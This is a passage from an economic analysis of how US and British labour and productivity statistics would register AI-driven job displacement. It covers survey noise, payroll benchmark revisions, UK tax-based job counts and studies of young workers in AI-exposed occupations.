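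Pooling three years of responses makes a sudden change look gradual. Suppose employment in one occupation falls by 30 percent at the start of 2026 and stays at that level, and the bureau gives each year's responses equal weight. (Its real method is more complicated.) The 2026 estimate, published in spring 2027, combines one year of lower employment with two normal years and shows a fall of only 10 percent. The next estimate shows 20 percent. The full 30 percent appears in spring 2029, more than three years after the jobs disappeared.

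The household survey records occupations every month, but its sample is small. It covers about 60,000 eligible households, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note*, out of roughly 130 million in the country, so each one represents about 2,200. A group of 100,000 young programmers would contribute around 45 people to the sample, or about 30 after nonresponse. With 30 people, the estimate would typically be off by nearly a fifth through chance alone. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists small groups among the limits of its household data, along with changes in occupation codes and noisy population adjustments.

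Industry figures are a poor substitute because companies can move work between industries without changing the work. The Congressional Research Service notes that US manufacturers contracted out so much production work to staffing agencies in the 1990s that factory production jobs appeared to rise or fall depending on whether those workers were counted. If a bank replaces its own support staff with a contractor's, the financial industry loses jobs even though no support work has disappeared.

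New kinds of work take even longer to appear in the statistics, because an occupation needs its own code before anyone can count it separately. The current Standard Occupational Classification dates from 2018, when data scientists first got their own code. Until then, they were part of "Mathematical Occupations - All Other". The government began work on the next version in 2024 and plans to use it from 2028. If employers start reporting under the new codes that year, the first estimate with three full years of data under them would cover 2028 to 2030 and come out in spring 2031, more than eight years after ChatGPT's release.

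The delay in updating occupation codes hides new kinds of jobs more than it hides losses in existing ones. Customer support already has a code, so analysts can see employment in it fall. Someone whose whole job is to check an AI system's answers has no code and is counted in whichever existing category seems closest. This affects only figures by occupation, because the payroll total counts workers whatever their titles. An outdated classification therefore cannot make that total show a national job loss that didn't happen.

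### How long a change takes to stand out

Suppose monthly job growth has a steady pace, and then AI lowers that pace by $d$ jobs a month for good. Each published figure also contains a random error with standard deviation $s$, which economists call noise. Averaging $n$ months reduces the error to $s/\sqrt{n}$, as long as the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one month does not affect the error in the next. By a common rule, a change stands out when it is at least twice the remaining error:

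$$d \ge \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \left(\frac{2s}{d}\right)^2$$

Because of the square, a change half as large takes four times as long to detect. The result $n$ is a typical time, since after $n$ months the average has only about an even chance of passing the threshold.

Suppose AI eliminates 50,000 jobs a month and output does not change. If payroll noise is 75,000 jobs, the loss stands out after $(2 \times 75{,}000/50{,}000)^2 = 9$ months.

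The same loss of 50,000 jobs a month also raises output per hour. It removes 600,000 jobs a year, or 0.38 percent of the 158.6 million US payroll jobs in Nevada Workforce's *US Economic Summary* (2026). If output and hours per job don't change, labour productivity grows about 0.38 percentage points a year faster. If the noise in quarterly productivity growth is 2.5 points, the gain stands out after $(2 \times 2.5/0.38)^2$, or about 173 quarters (43 years).

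### Published noise in place of assumed noise

The noise assumed for payrolls is close to the real figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by industry, monthly changes, with confidence intervals* (2026) gives a margin of 122,300 jobs either way for September 2026, at 90 percent confidence, which implies noise of about 74,000. Maxfield's *Revisions in Payroll Data* (2025) gives similar values of 81,687 for a month's first estimate and 72,680 for its second. Detection would take about eleven months with the first value and between eight and nine with the second.

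However, the errors are not independent. The bureau also publishes margins for changes over three, six and twelve months, and these grow much more slowly than they would if the errors were independent. The table converts them to two standard errors to match the rule above.

| Months | Jobs lost so far | Margin if errors were independent | Margin from published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 149,000 | 149,000 |
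| 3 | 150,000 | 258,000 | 205,000 |
| 6 | 300,000 | 364,000 | 262,000 |
| 12 | 600,000 | 515,000 | 341,000 |

Errors in nearby months evidently cancel in part, so the loss stands out after about five months instead of nine.

A change in employment stands out even sooner when it is concentrated in one industry. The information industry, which includes software publishing and broadcasting, lost 10,000 jobs in September 2026, within that month's margin of error of 15,200. Over three months it lost 24,000 jobs, just past the margin of 23,600, and over twelve months it lost 120,000, three times the margin for that period. The bureau's figures don't include reasons for the decline.

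The unemployment rate is less sensitive. A monthly change has to reach 0.21 percentage points to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*, and only two months between January 2024 and March 2026 had a change that large. In a labour force of about 170 million, 50,000 newly unemployed people each month would raise the rate by 0.03 points a month. A rise of 0.21 points would take at least seven months, even if none of them found another job or stopped looking.

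Two published figures for the noise in productivity growth measure different things. *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) compares the first estimate for each quarter from 2000 to 2015 with the estimate five years later. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.17 points, which is measurement error alone. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) reports a standard deviation of nearly 4 points for quarterly growth since 1947. That figure includes real swings in the economy, which an analyst looking for AI's effects would also have to rule out.

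Productivity errors may cancel too, but no published margins show how much. In the most favourable case, each error reverses completely in the next period. The error in the total change then stays at $s$ however long the wait, and the change stands out after $2s/d$ periods instead of $(2s/d)^2$. The table gives both extremes.

| Series | Noise | Detection time if errors are independent | Detection time if each error reverses |
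|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll growth, published margin | 74,000 jobs | 9 months | 3 months |
| Productivity growth, assumed noise | 2.5 points | 43 years | 3.3 years |
| Productivity growth, measurement error only | 2.17 points | 33 years | 2.9 years |
| Productivity growth, all variation since 1947 | 4 points | 111 years | 5.3 years |

The true delay for productivity is probably much longer than the favourable figures. Glaser and colleagues found that when the bureau corrects one quarter's level of output or hours, it tends to correct the previous quarter's level in the same direction and by a similar amount. So errors in the level last, and the next quarter's growth rate does not reverse them. They also found that first estimates of productivity growth were 0.32 points too high on average. That bias is nearly as large as the effect in the example, and averaging would not remove it.

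Most of the noise comes from output. In the same comparison, the standard deviation of revisions was 2.13 points for output growth and 0.90 for growth in hours. An analyst who sees hours falling therefore cannot yet tell whether output held up, and so cannot distinguish a productivity gain from a slump.

### Steady baselines and business cycles

The calculation so far assumes that the analyst knows how many jobs the economy would have added without AI, which nobody knows. Payrolls grew by 496,000 in the year to September 2026, and 394,000 of that came in the last six months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Average growth rose from 17,000 jobs a month in the first six months to 66,000 in the last six. If AI had then begun to eliminate 50,000 jobs a month, growth would have fallen to about 16,000, close to its pace six months earlier. Most of the rise came from government, which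 cut about 210,000 jobs in the first six months and only 6,000 in the last six.

If errors are independent, an analyst who has to estimate the baseline from an equally long stretch of earlier data needs twice as many months after the change, or 18 instead of nine. Esposito and Zhang judge that payroll evidence cannot detect a fall of less than 0.5 percent. This implies a similar delay, because at a loss of 50,000 jobs a month, employment takes about 16 months to fall that far.

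Business cycles are a bigger problem for productivity. Growth in output per hour usually falls in a recession and rises sharply at the start of a recovery, so a gain from AI can look like an ordinary rebound. Kahn and Rich showed that a model that also used wages and consumption would have detected the pickup of the late 1990s within about two years, but that pickup was about four times as large as the one in the example.

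Publishing productivity data faster would do little to show a change in the trend sooner. In *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) found that the largest reason economists revise their estimates of past productivity trends is the productivity growth that follows, though corrections to old data and publication delays also matter. For example, the Congressional Budget Office first put trend TFP growth for 2010 at 1.2 percent and in 2021 raised it to about 3 percent. The official figure for actual TFP growth in 2010 had been around 3 percent throughout, but the office changed its view of how much of that growth was temporary.

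### Missing answers and a missing month

Published margins of error cover the error from surveying only a sample, but not the error from people and firms that fail to answer, and response rates to federal surveys have been falling. Goldschlag reports that only 10 to 15 percent of firms answer the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, so a panel of 200,000 firms yields 20,000 to 30,000 answers. The household survey's response rate was 64.3 percent in January 2026, partly because of winter storms, according to Wichita Liberty's *January 2026 Jobs Report* (2026).

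Late responses affect the payroll survey more. It counts jobs in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and the first estimate usually comes out about three weeks later. Maxfield reports that from 2020 to 2023 the bureau had on average 68.3 percent of the responses by then, 89.0 percent a month later and 92.8 percent a month after that. The tax-based census has far better coverage because the law requires nearly all employers to file.

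Companies that open or close are the hardest to count. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics slides, the bureau often cannot tell a closed business from one that has not replied during monthly collection. It therefore assumes that firms that have not replied follow the same employment trend as the rest. The jobs this wrongly counts at closed firms roughly offset the jobs missed at new firms that are not yet in the sample. A statistical model, fitted to the past five years of tax records, estimates the remaining gap. If AI led people to start many more companies than in those five years, or drove many more out of business, the first counts could miss much of the effect on jobs until the yearly correction of payrolls.

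The federal government shutdown of October 1 to November 12, 2025 left a permanent gap in the unemployment data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no household survey data for October, so that month has no unemployment rate. Employers could look up their October payrolls afterwards, and the bureau published that job count in December along with November's. The September jobs report came out about seven weeks late, on November 20.

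The data permanently lost for October 2025 were therefore from the one monthly survey that records both age and occupation. An analyst measuring how young programmers fared in the year to October 2026 has no starting figure. The Census Bureau also widened its question on AI use in November 2025, so autumn 2025 is an awkward baseline for AI adoption as well as for jobs.

### Applying the calendar and the noise to the hypothesis

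Suppose the loss of 50,000 jobs a month begins in January 2027, in an otherwise steady economy. It stands out in the payroll report of early June 2027 if five months of data are enough, or in the report of early October if nine are needed. In the most favourable case for productivity, where only measurement error matters and every error reverses, the gain stands out after twelve quarters. The figure for the twelfth quarter comes out around February 2030, between two and three years after the job loss stands out. If the errors are independent, the gap is about three decades.

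The release calendar accounts for less than three months of this delay, and noise in the data accounts for nearly all the rest. A moderate job loss would become visible years before the productivity gain that must arithmetically accompany it, even without the hidden investment or late-counted work that the J-curve describes.

The gap shrinks quickly as the event grows. If AI eliminated 200,000 jobs a month, the first payroll report would probably show it, and annual productivity growth would rise by about 1.5 percentage points. Measurement error alone would then hide the productivity gain for three to eight quarters.

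If companies instead keep their staff and use AI to produce more, payrolls won't show a loss and the hypothesis fails. A gain of 1.5 points a year from higher output would still take three to eight quarters to appear in the productivity figures, but no change in the job figures would come before it.

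## What revisions to job counts revealed

Judging by the published margins of error for US payrolls, a steady loss of 50,000 jobs a month would stand out within five to nine months. But those margins cover only the error from surveying a sample of employers. In the year to March 2025, the payroll survey overstated job growth by 862,000, or about 72,000 a month. An error that large could have hidden a loss of 50,000 jobs a month from the published totals for the whole year.

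### How the yearly correction works

The monthly survey covers about 622,000 worksites with roughly a quarter of all payroll jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Net Birth-Death Model*. The bureau takes the job growth at employers that answered both this month and last month and applies it to last month's national total. An error in one month therefore stays in every later total until the bureau corrects it.

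The bureau makes that correction, called the benchmark revision, once a year, using the staff and wage reports that employers must file every quarter for unemployment insurance. These tax records cover about 97 percent of the jobs that the survey is meant to count, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025). The bureau fills in the rest from other sources, such as railway pension records. It then replaces its March estimate with the new count and publishes the result the following February.

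The bureau also adjusts the months on either side of March. For the eleven months before, it assumes that the error grew at a steady rate and corrects each month to match. For the nine months after, it applies the growth the survey had already recorded to the corrected March level, along with new forecasts for firms that open and close.

Spreading the error evenly across months hides the date of any job loss that the survey missed. Suppose 300,000 support jobs disappear in July 2024, and the bureau learns of it only from the tax records for March 2025. The corrected series will subtract another 25,000 jobs each month from April 2024 through March 2025, so the loss seems to start three months before anyone was laid off. Decker (2026) makes the general point in *Measuring Payroll Employment* that the benchmark adds little information about individual months. Researchers who want to compare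 job losses with the release date of an AI system need the tax records themselves, which have a separate count for each month.

The benchmark also corrects only the number of jobs. Average weekly hours come entirely from the employers that answer the survey, so if companies respond to AI by cutting everyone's hours, the tax records will not show it. The unemployment rate has no benchmark because no complete count of unemployed people exists.

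### Firms that open and close

A new business cannot enter the survey sample until at least a year after it hires its first employee, so the bureau relies partly on its statistical model to estimate jobs at firms that open and close. Decker explains that the forecast for any quarter uses tax records only through the same quarter of the previous year.

The model works well while firms open and close in their usual pattern. Suppose the jobs it estimates have averaged 100,000 a month, then fall to 60,000 because fewer people are starting companies. The model keeps adding 100,000 a month until the slowdown appears in the tax records. After a year, the payroll estimate is 480,000 too high, even if every employer in the survey reported correctly. The estimate would be too low if AI led to many new companies that hired quickly.

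Decker calculates that the forecast accounted for more than 70 percent of the private job growth published for the year to March 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges "persistent and relatively large" forecast errors since the 2020 benchmark.

Decker attributes only 14 percent of the 2025 overcount to the model, partly because the bureau had already recalculated its forecasts for April to October 2024 using current survey answers. That recalculation shrank the eventual revision by about 200,000 jobs. Most of the remaining error came from the survey. Employers that did not answer may have grown more slowly than those that did, and some employers' answers did not match their own tax filings.

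Errors in the survey are harder to fix than errors in the model because answering is compulsory in only five states and Puerto Rico. Since January 2026 the bureau has used current survey answers in its forecast every month, so the model responds to changes sooner but depends more on the survey that caused most of the 2025 error.

### How job growth for 2025 shrank

On February 11, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its count of jobs in March 2025 by 898,000 with seasonal adjustment and 862,000 (0.5 percent) without it, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026). The average revision over the previous ten years, ignoring sign, was 0.2 percent. Decker reports that the revision for private employers was the largest since 2009. The bureau's revision lowered estimated job growth in the year to March 2025 from about 1.76 million to roughly 0.9 million.

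The same release cut growth for calendar year 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and the figure has kept falling since then.

| Stage | Job growth in 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the benchmark | 584,000 | n/a |
| February 2026 | 181,000 | Benchmark, new forecasts and seasonal adjustment |
| March 2026 | About 116,000 | Late answers turned December's gain of 48,000 into a loss of 17,000 |
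| February 2027, if the preliminary benchmark holds | Roughly 57,000 | Tax records for March 2026 |

The March 2026 row subtracts the December revision, reported in Fox Business' *US economy shed 92,000 jobs in February, well below expectations* (2026), from the February total. The last row is a projection from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026), published on August 28, which estimated the overcount for March 2026 at 79,000 jobs, or 0.1 percent. If the bureau spreads that overcount evenly over twelve months, about 59,000 of it falls in 2025. The preliminary overcount for private employers alone was 178,000, so the survey must have undercounted government jobs by about 99,000.

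The 898,000 jobs that the benchmark removed had never existed, so the revision is not a count of people who lost their jobs. Payrolls still grew over the period. But displacement would also look like this if companies stopped hiring instead of laying people off.

Revisions are larger, as a percentage, for individual industries than for total employment. The bureau lowered its count for March 2024 by 598,000 jobs in total. It lowered the count for professional and business services by 380,000 (1.7 percent) and for the information industry by 63,000 (2.1 percent). Many people in these industries do work that AI can help with, but the revision alone does not show that AI displaced workers.

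The longer record suggests that the survey is slow to follow any change in the industry's growth. It undercounted information jobs by 0.5 to 3.0 percent in every benchmark from 2017 to 2022, then overcounted them in 2023 and 2024. From 2014 to 2024, the average correction to information jobs was about 50,000, larger than the published twelve-month margin of about 40,000. An average correction would not erase the industry's loss of 120,000 jobs in the year to September 2026, but that estimate is less certain than the margin implies.

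### How one overcount hides two changes

Suppose true hours are $H$ and the statistics record $(1+e)H$, while output $Y$ is correct. Measured productivity is then

$$\frac{Y}{(1+e)H}\approx(1-e)\,\frac{Y}{H}$$

Overcounting jobs by 1 percent hides a job shortfall of that size and understates productivity by about 1 percent. For September 2025, the bureau first recorded 159.593 million jobs and later revised that to 158.548 million, so the first count was 1.045 million, or 0.66 percent, too high. If output and hours per job were correct, productivity was therefore about 0.66 percent higher than the statistics had shown.

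The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the new job counts into its productivity release of March 5, 2026. It lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left its output estimates unchanged. For the third quarter of 2025, it kept output growth at 5.4 percent, revised growth in hours from 0.5 to 0.2 percent, and revised productivity growth from 4.9 to 5.2 percent. For 2024 as a whole, it revised productivity growth from 2.8 to 3.0 percent.

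Estimated productivity growth over the current business cycle, which began in the fourth quarter of 2019, rose from 2.0 percent a year in the earlier release to 2.2 percent in the March release. Output growth was 2.6 percent a year in both, while growth in hours fell from 0.6 to 0.4 percent. The benchmark lowered the job count by 0.66 percent, which adds about 0.11 percentage points a year to productivity growth when spread over five and three-quarter years. The March release also included the fourth quarter of 2025, when productivity grew 2.8 percent, and that added about 0.03 points. Rounding probably accounts for the rest.

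Official figures showed the missing jobs on February 11 and the additional productivity on March 5, 22 days later. By then, about 20 months had passed since the end of the earliest affected quarter. Specialists could have estimated both sooner, because the tax records for early 2025 came out that September and economists have methods for benchmarking early. Once they had found the missing jobs, they could have found the additional productivity immediately by dividing the same output by fewer jobs. For this kind of error, the evidence goes against the hypothesis that displacement shows up before productivity gains.

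On January 8, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported productivity growth of 4.9 percent for the third quarter of 2025, a month before the benchmark revision removed most of that year's job growth. To someone who followed only the headlines, the productivity gain seemed to come before the job slowdown. This is weak evidence of a reversed order, because quarterly growth often swings by several points and productivity had grown only 1.9 percent over the four quarters ending then.

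### When output changes instead

Output estimates are also revised, which can change measured productivity growth even when the job count stays the same. The table compares an earlier and a later estimate for each of three quarters, using the two productivity releases and Quartz (2026). All figures are annualised growth rates in percent.

| Quarter | Output | Hours | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
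| Second of 2025 | 4.4, then 5.2 | 1.1, then 1.0 | 3.3, then 4.1 |
| Third of 2025 | 5.4, then 5.4 | 0.5, then 0.2 | 4.9, then 5.2 |
| First of 2026 | 1.5, then 1.0 | 0.7, then 0.7 | 0.8, then 0.3 |

The government cut its estimate of productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 percent because it lowered its estimate of output growth by half a percentage point. Economists in a Reuters survey had expected a revision to 0.5 percent. The government also cut its estimate of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) that quarter from 2.0 to 1.6 percent, mainly because of weaker investment and consumer spending. Nobody could have predicted this revision from tax records on jobs.

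Quartz also reports productivity growth of 1.6 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025, down from a first estimate of 2.8 percent. The bureau's estimate of growth over the business cycle went from 1.8 percent a year, in its figures to mid-2025, to 2.0, then 2.2, then 2.1 percent within about nine months. A gain of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points from AI would be hard to see in a series that changes this much between releases.

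First estimates of productivity are less reliable than first estimates of jobs partly because productivity is a ratio. If errors in output and hours moved together, they would cancel. The comparison by Glaser and colleagues, which put the standard deviation of revisions at 2.13 points for output growth, 0.90 for hours and 2.17 for productivity, shows how little they do. With $\rho$ for the correlation between the two sets of revisions,

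$$2.17^2=2.13^2+0.90^2-2\rho\,(2.13)(0.90)$$

which gives $\rho\approx0.17$. Output and hours themselves usually rise and fall together over a business cycle, so much of their growth cancels in the ratio. Their errors mostly do not cancel, and a given error is therefore large relative to the productivity growth that economists are trying to measure.

The average bias does not help correct individual estimates. First estimates had been 0.32 points too high on average, so an analyst correcting for this in January 2026 would have lowered the recent figures, but the benchmark then raised them.

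Output figures also take longer to correct. By February 2026, Decker notes, the payroll figures incorporated a nearly complete count of jobs up to March 2025, while the monthly retail and manufacturing surveys behind GDP incorporated annual data only up to 2022. Annual revisions to GDP have averaged 0.7 percent of GDP since 2004, more than twice the 0.3 percent average for private payrolls. These differences are the strongest support for the hypothesis in the revision record. If AI raises productivity mainly by raising output, statisticians may need several years longer to finalize estimates of the gain than of any job losses.

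### Two counts of British workers

Britain has had a similar problem with its job count, but its two counts ran side by side. Its official productivity figures long relied on the Labour Force Survey, which asks households about their work. Response rates fell so far that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended the survey in October 2023. The other count comes from the payroll tax system, in which employers tell the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, whom they pay.

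Using these tax records to count workers, Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026) estimate in *UK national productivity trends* that output per worker rose 2.8 percent between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Using the Labour Force Survey, the rise was 0.3 percent. In the July version, whose data ended one quarter earlier, they estimated a rise of 2.4 percent from tax records.

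The difference comes from the number of workers. Du (2026, *The boom in the denominator*) reports that over the six quarters to early 2026 the survey showed 377,000 more employees, while the tax records showed 133,000 fewer. Output rose 2.1 percent over those quarters, and the labour measure that Barbas and colleagues prefer fell 0.3 percent. The survey therefore hid both a fall in jobs and a rise in productivity. In the United States, the overcount hid slower job growth rather than a fall in jobs.

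Barbas and colleagues trust the tax data mainly because the survey has had trouble reaching a representative sample since the pandemic. The tax records cover nearly all employees (Resolution Foundation, 2026), so they do not depend on who responds to a survey. Barbas and colleagues also found that several measures of inflation-adjusted pay rose along with the tax-based productivity series. Du considers this real but not decisive support, because average and median pay also rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs.

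ONS's *Productivity flash estimate and overview, UK* (2026) gives a more specific explanation for the gap, which is that the agency has improved the survey since January 2024 and it now reaches more people with jobs. Suppose 75 of every 100 adults have a job throughout, but the survey finds only 73 of them before the improvements and all 75 afterwards. It would record employment growth of 2.7 percent when employment hadn't changed, and productivity growth would look too low by a similar amount. The opposite happened while the survey was getting worse. Du cites an ONS official's point that the survey overstated productivity growth in the run-up to 2023, so the weak recent growth in the survey-based figures partly offsets that earlier overstatement.

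The tax records have gaps of their own:

- **Self-employed people.** They are not on a payroll. The ONS adds them from the Labour Force Survey, while the Resolution Foundation counts them from tax returns.
- **Employees outside the payroll tax system.** The ONS makes no adjustment for them.
- **Hours.** The payroll records do not include hours worked, so the ONS multiplied the tax-based number of workers by average hours from the Labour Force Survey. A staffing mistake in that survey in May 2026 therefore also affected the tax-based figure, and the ONS estimates that growth in output per hour would have been 0.6 percent instead of 0.7.

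Du adds that the tax authority has dropped a plan to make employers report detailed hours, so the last of these gaps will remain.

The ONS recommended the tax-based series in June 2026 and replaced it in November with a new method that calculates hours from usual working time, leave, sickness and other components (ONS 2026). In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour fell 0.2 percent according to the survey, but grew 0.7 percent according to tax records and 1.7 percent under the new method. The last figure also reflects revisions to output. By the third quarter, output per worker was 2.6 percent above its 2019 average according to the survey, the kind of series used in earlier British budget forecasts, compared with 5.5 percent according to tax records and 5.6 percent under the new method. The last two figures are close partly because the new method uses the tax records' growth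 in employees for the latest quarter.

### Explanations other than AI

Neither the US nor the British revisions show that AI affected jobs. A benchmark compares two counts of the same jobs, and neither count includes employers' reasons for hiring or not hiring. There were other reasons for weak US job growth in 2025. Federal employment, for example, fell by 327,000, or 10.9 percent, between October 2024 and January 2026.

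In Britain, the Resolution Foundation's *Forget the hype and gloom* reports that the productivity recovery is spread across the economy and does not come from an AI boom. Du cites the foundation's estimate that 77 percent of the improvement in productivity growth comes from slower growth in hours. GDP grew 1.3 percent a year over the two years to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.0 percent a year from 2016 to 2019.

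Du suggests that weaker firms may be closing and stronger ones hiring some of their staff. For example, two catering companies might have ten workers each, who produce £30 an hour at one and £50 at the other, for an average of £40. If the weaker company closes and the stronger one hires five of its workers, who then also produce £50 an hour, the average rises to £50, although neither company has improved and five people are out of work. Comparing industries would not reveal this, because both companies are in the same one. British firms did close faster than new ones opened in 2024, with an exit rate of 14 percent and an entry rate of 12.6 percent.

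In April 2025 the British government also raised employers' payroll taxes and the minimum wage. A restaurant that cuts two waiters because they now cost more looks the same in these totals as one that replaces two booking clerks with software. Telling them apart requires data on which firms and occupations lost jobs.

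## What employment studies show about displacement

In August 2025, a private company's payroll records gave the first clear sign that employment in AI-exposed occupations was lagging behind employment in other occupations, though only among workers aged 22 to 25. The official household survey showed nothing comparable. The first study of official records to support the finding came out about eight months later.

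### Payroll records

ADP runs the payrolls of American firms that employ more than 26 million people. Its monthly records include ages and job titles, so economists can follow groups that are too small for official surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used them to report a 16 percent relative fall in employment since late 2022 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. (Brynjolfsson also worked on the productivity J-curve, with different colleagues.)

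"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" covers only firms that appear in ADP's payroll records every month from January 2021, because otherwise a company's switch to ADP would look like a burst of hiring. That leaves between 3.5 and 5 million workers. The study matches job titles to standard occupations and sorts the occupations into fifths by an estimate of how much of the work language models could do. It then compares employment in each fifth with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

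The 16 percent figure also accounts for shocks to individual firms. It comes from comparing jobs within the same firm in the same month, so if a company cuts staff of every kind because its borrowing costs rise, the cut does not count as an effect of AI exposure.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) lead with a simpler measure. By June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown about 10 percent in the other three. If it had kept pace, employment in the exposed jobs would have been 1.10 times its starting level instead of 0.89 times, so the shortfall is

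$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 19\text{ percent}$$

The headline figures in successive versions rose from 13 to 16 to 19 percent, partly because the method changed. The first two figures allow for shocks to firms, and the third does not. Without that adjustment, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months.

The evidence from comparisons within firms has weakened. The August 2025 paper reported a gap of 11.7 log points for the most exposed fifth (a log point is close to one percent for changes this small). After Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the data and improved the matching of job titles to occupations, the same test gave 5.3 log points, which chance could easily explain. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth rose from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. The gap persists in these records, but its size depends a good deal on the method.

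Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4 percent.

A loss among young workers barely changes a total like that. The two most exposed fifths of occupations held about 57 percent of the age group's jobs, so an 11 percent fall in those occupations removed about 6 percent of the group's jobs. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the loss comes to at most 0.6 percent of all jobs over 43 months. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of it.

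The best evidence that AI reduced young workers' employment comes from data on how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classifies Claude conversations by whether the model does a task in place of the user or helps the user do it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation of exposure to AI that replaces the user's work, and the effect shrank with age. Among workers over 40, employment was slightly higher with more exposure to AI that helps the user. Higher interest rates, another possible cause of the decline, would not obviously produce that pattern.

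ADP's payroll sample contains more AI-exposed jobs than national surveys do and few firms with under ten employees, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at small firms outside the sample. ADP helps fund the Stanford lab behind the research. The lab publishes occupation-level results every month, but outsiders cannot check the payroll records.

### Online profiles and job postings

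Revelio Labs sells workforce data, much of it drawn from online professional profiles and job postings. It launched a monthly tracker of AI's effects in July 2026, according to its *Ben Zweig on CNBC*. Esposito and Zhang report that the tracker applies the ADP comparison to profiles. They report that by August 2026 it showed a gap of 20 percent for the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations, close to ADP's figure, and a gap of 7 percent for workers of all ages, larger than ADP's records suggest.

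The tracker's figures for job postings are less steady. In the September edition of Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), postings in the most exposed occupations were 29 percent below those in the least exposed, compared with 40 percent in July. Displacement that builds up over years would not shrink by a quarter in two months, so much of the change is probably noise.

Job postings also do not always lead to hires. Revelio Labs reported in its July edition that postings per hire had risen 264 percent in a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI tools can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

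Employment at firms that bought AI grew 10 percent over the next two years, according to a study cited in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Most of the growth was at the firms that spent the most on AI per employee. This growth is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, since a company that is already growing is more likely to buy new software.

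### The household survey

Studies of the official household survey have mostly found a stable job market. According to Money, the Yale Budget Lab (a policy research centre) and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that AI had made almost no discernible difference to the overall job market. A similar analysis by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, extended into 2026, found that the unemployment rate had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for those in the least exposed fifth.

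These results do not contradict ADP's, because they cover workers of all ages. The survey is too small to test the narrower claim, since a group of 100,000 young programmers yields only about 30 respondents. A comparison of two months also includes a chance error in each. With $n$ respondents in each month, the smallest fall that stands out is roughly

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 30 respondents from a group, the survey would show a clear fall in the group's employment only if it fell by more than half. For a fall of 20 percent to stand out, the survey would need about 200 respondents, which means a group of roughly 670,000 workers. Analysts can pool a year of surveys to get more respondents, but then they can no longer tell when the change happened.

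The Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey is much larger, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to check their results. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference within the margin of error. The same comparison in ADP's records showed a gap of 13.2 points.

The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 points in the official survey and 23.1 in ADP's records. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the most exposed jobs grew 24.5 points faster than the least exposed in the official survey but 7.4 points slower in ADP's records. Part of the difference may come from a change in the Census Bureau's population estimates for 2024. Counting respondents without adjusting for population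 widens the official gap to 4.7 points, which is still far from 13.2.

An official survey shows young people losing ground in office industries, but it provides little evidence that the ADP gap holds nationwide.

### Government records of jobs and wages

Esposito and Zhang found no link between exposure to language models and job losses in the official series on establishment job flows. Across 72 industries, workplaces already operating before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment between late 2022 and early 2026. That was no faster than before, and new workplaces added more jobs than these lost. The loss was 1.1 points larger in industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models, with a standard error of 1.9.

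Two standard errors either way gives a range from 2.7 points smaller to 4.9 points larger. The entire fall in jobs among young exposed workers in ADP's records is at most 0.6 percent of all jobs, and this range is too wide to detect an effect of that size. Industry totals also combine accountants with cleaners and graduates with managers.

The strictest limit on the size of any effect comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard linked government records to data on which workers used AI. According to Esposito and Zhang, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out any larger than 2 percent two years after adoption. SIEPR adds that people's tasks did change. The Danish result fits the American payroll evidence better than it first appears to, since experienced American workers in exposed jobs also kept pace. The Danish comparison would miss graduates whom no firm hires,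 because they have no earnings or hours to compare.

The clearest official evidence of job losses comes from the linked wage records, which count hires by age and industry. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), by Tucker at the Census Bureau, ranks combinations of state and industry by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, hires of workers aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, and employment in that age group fell 12 percent over the next ten quarters. Employment for the same age group held steady in less exposed industries.

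### People who were never hired

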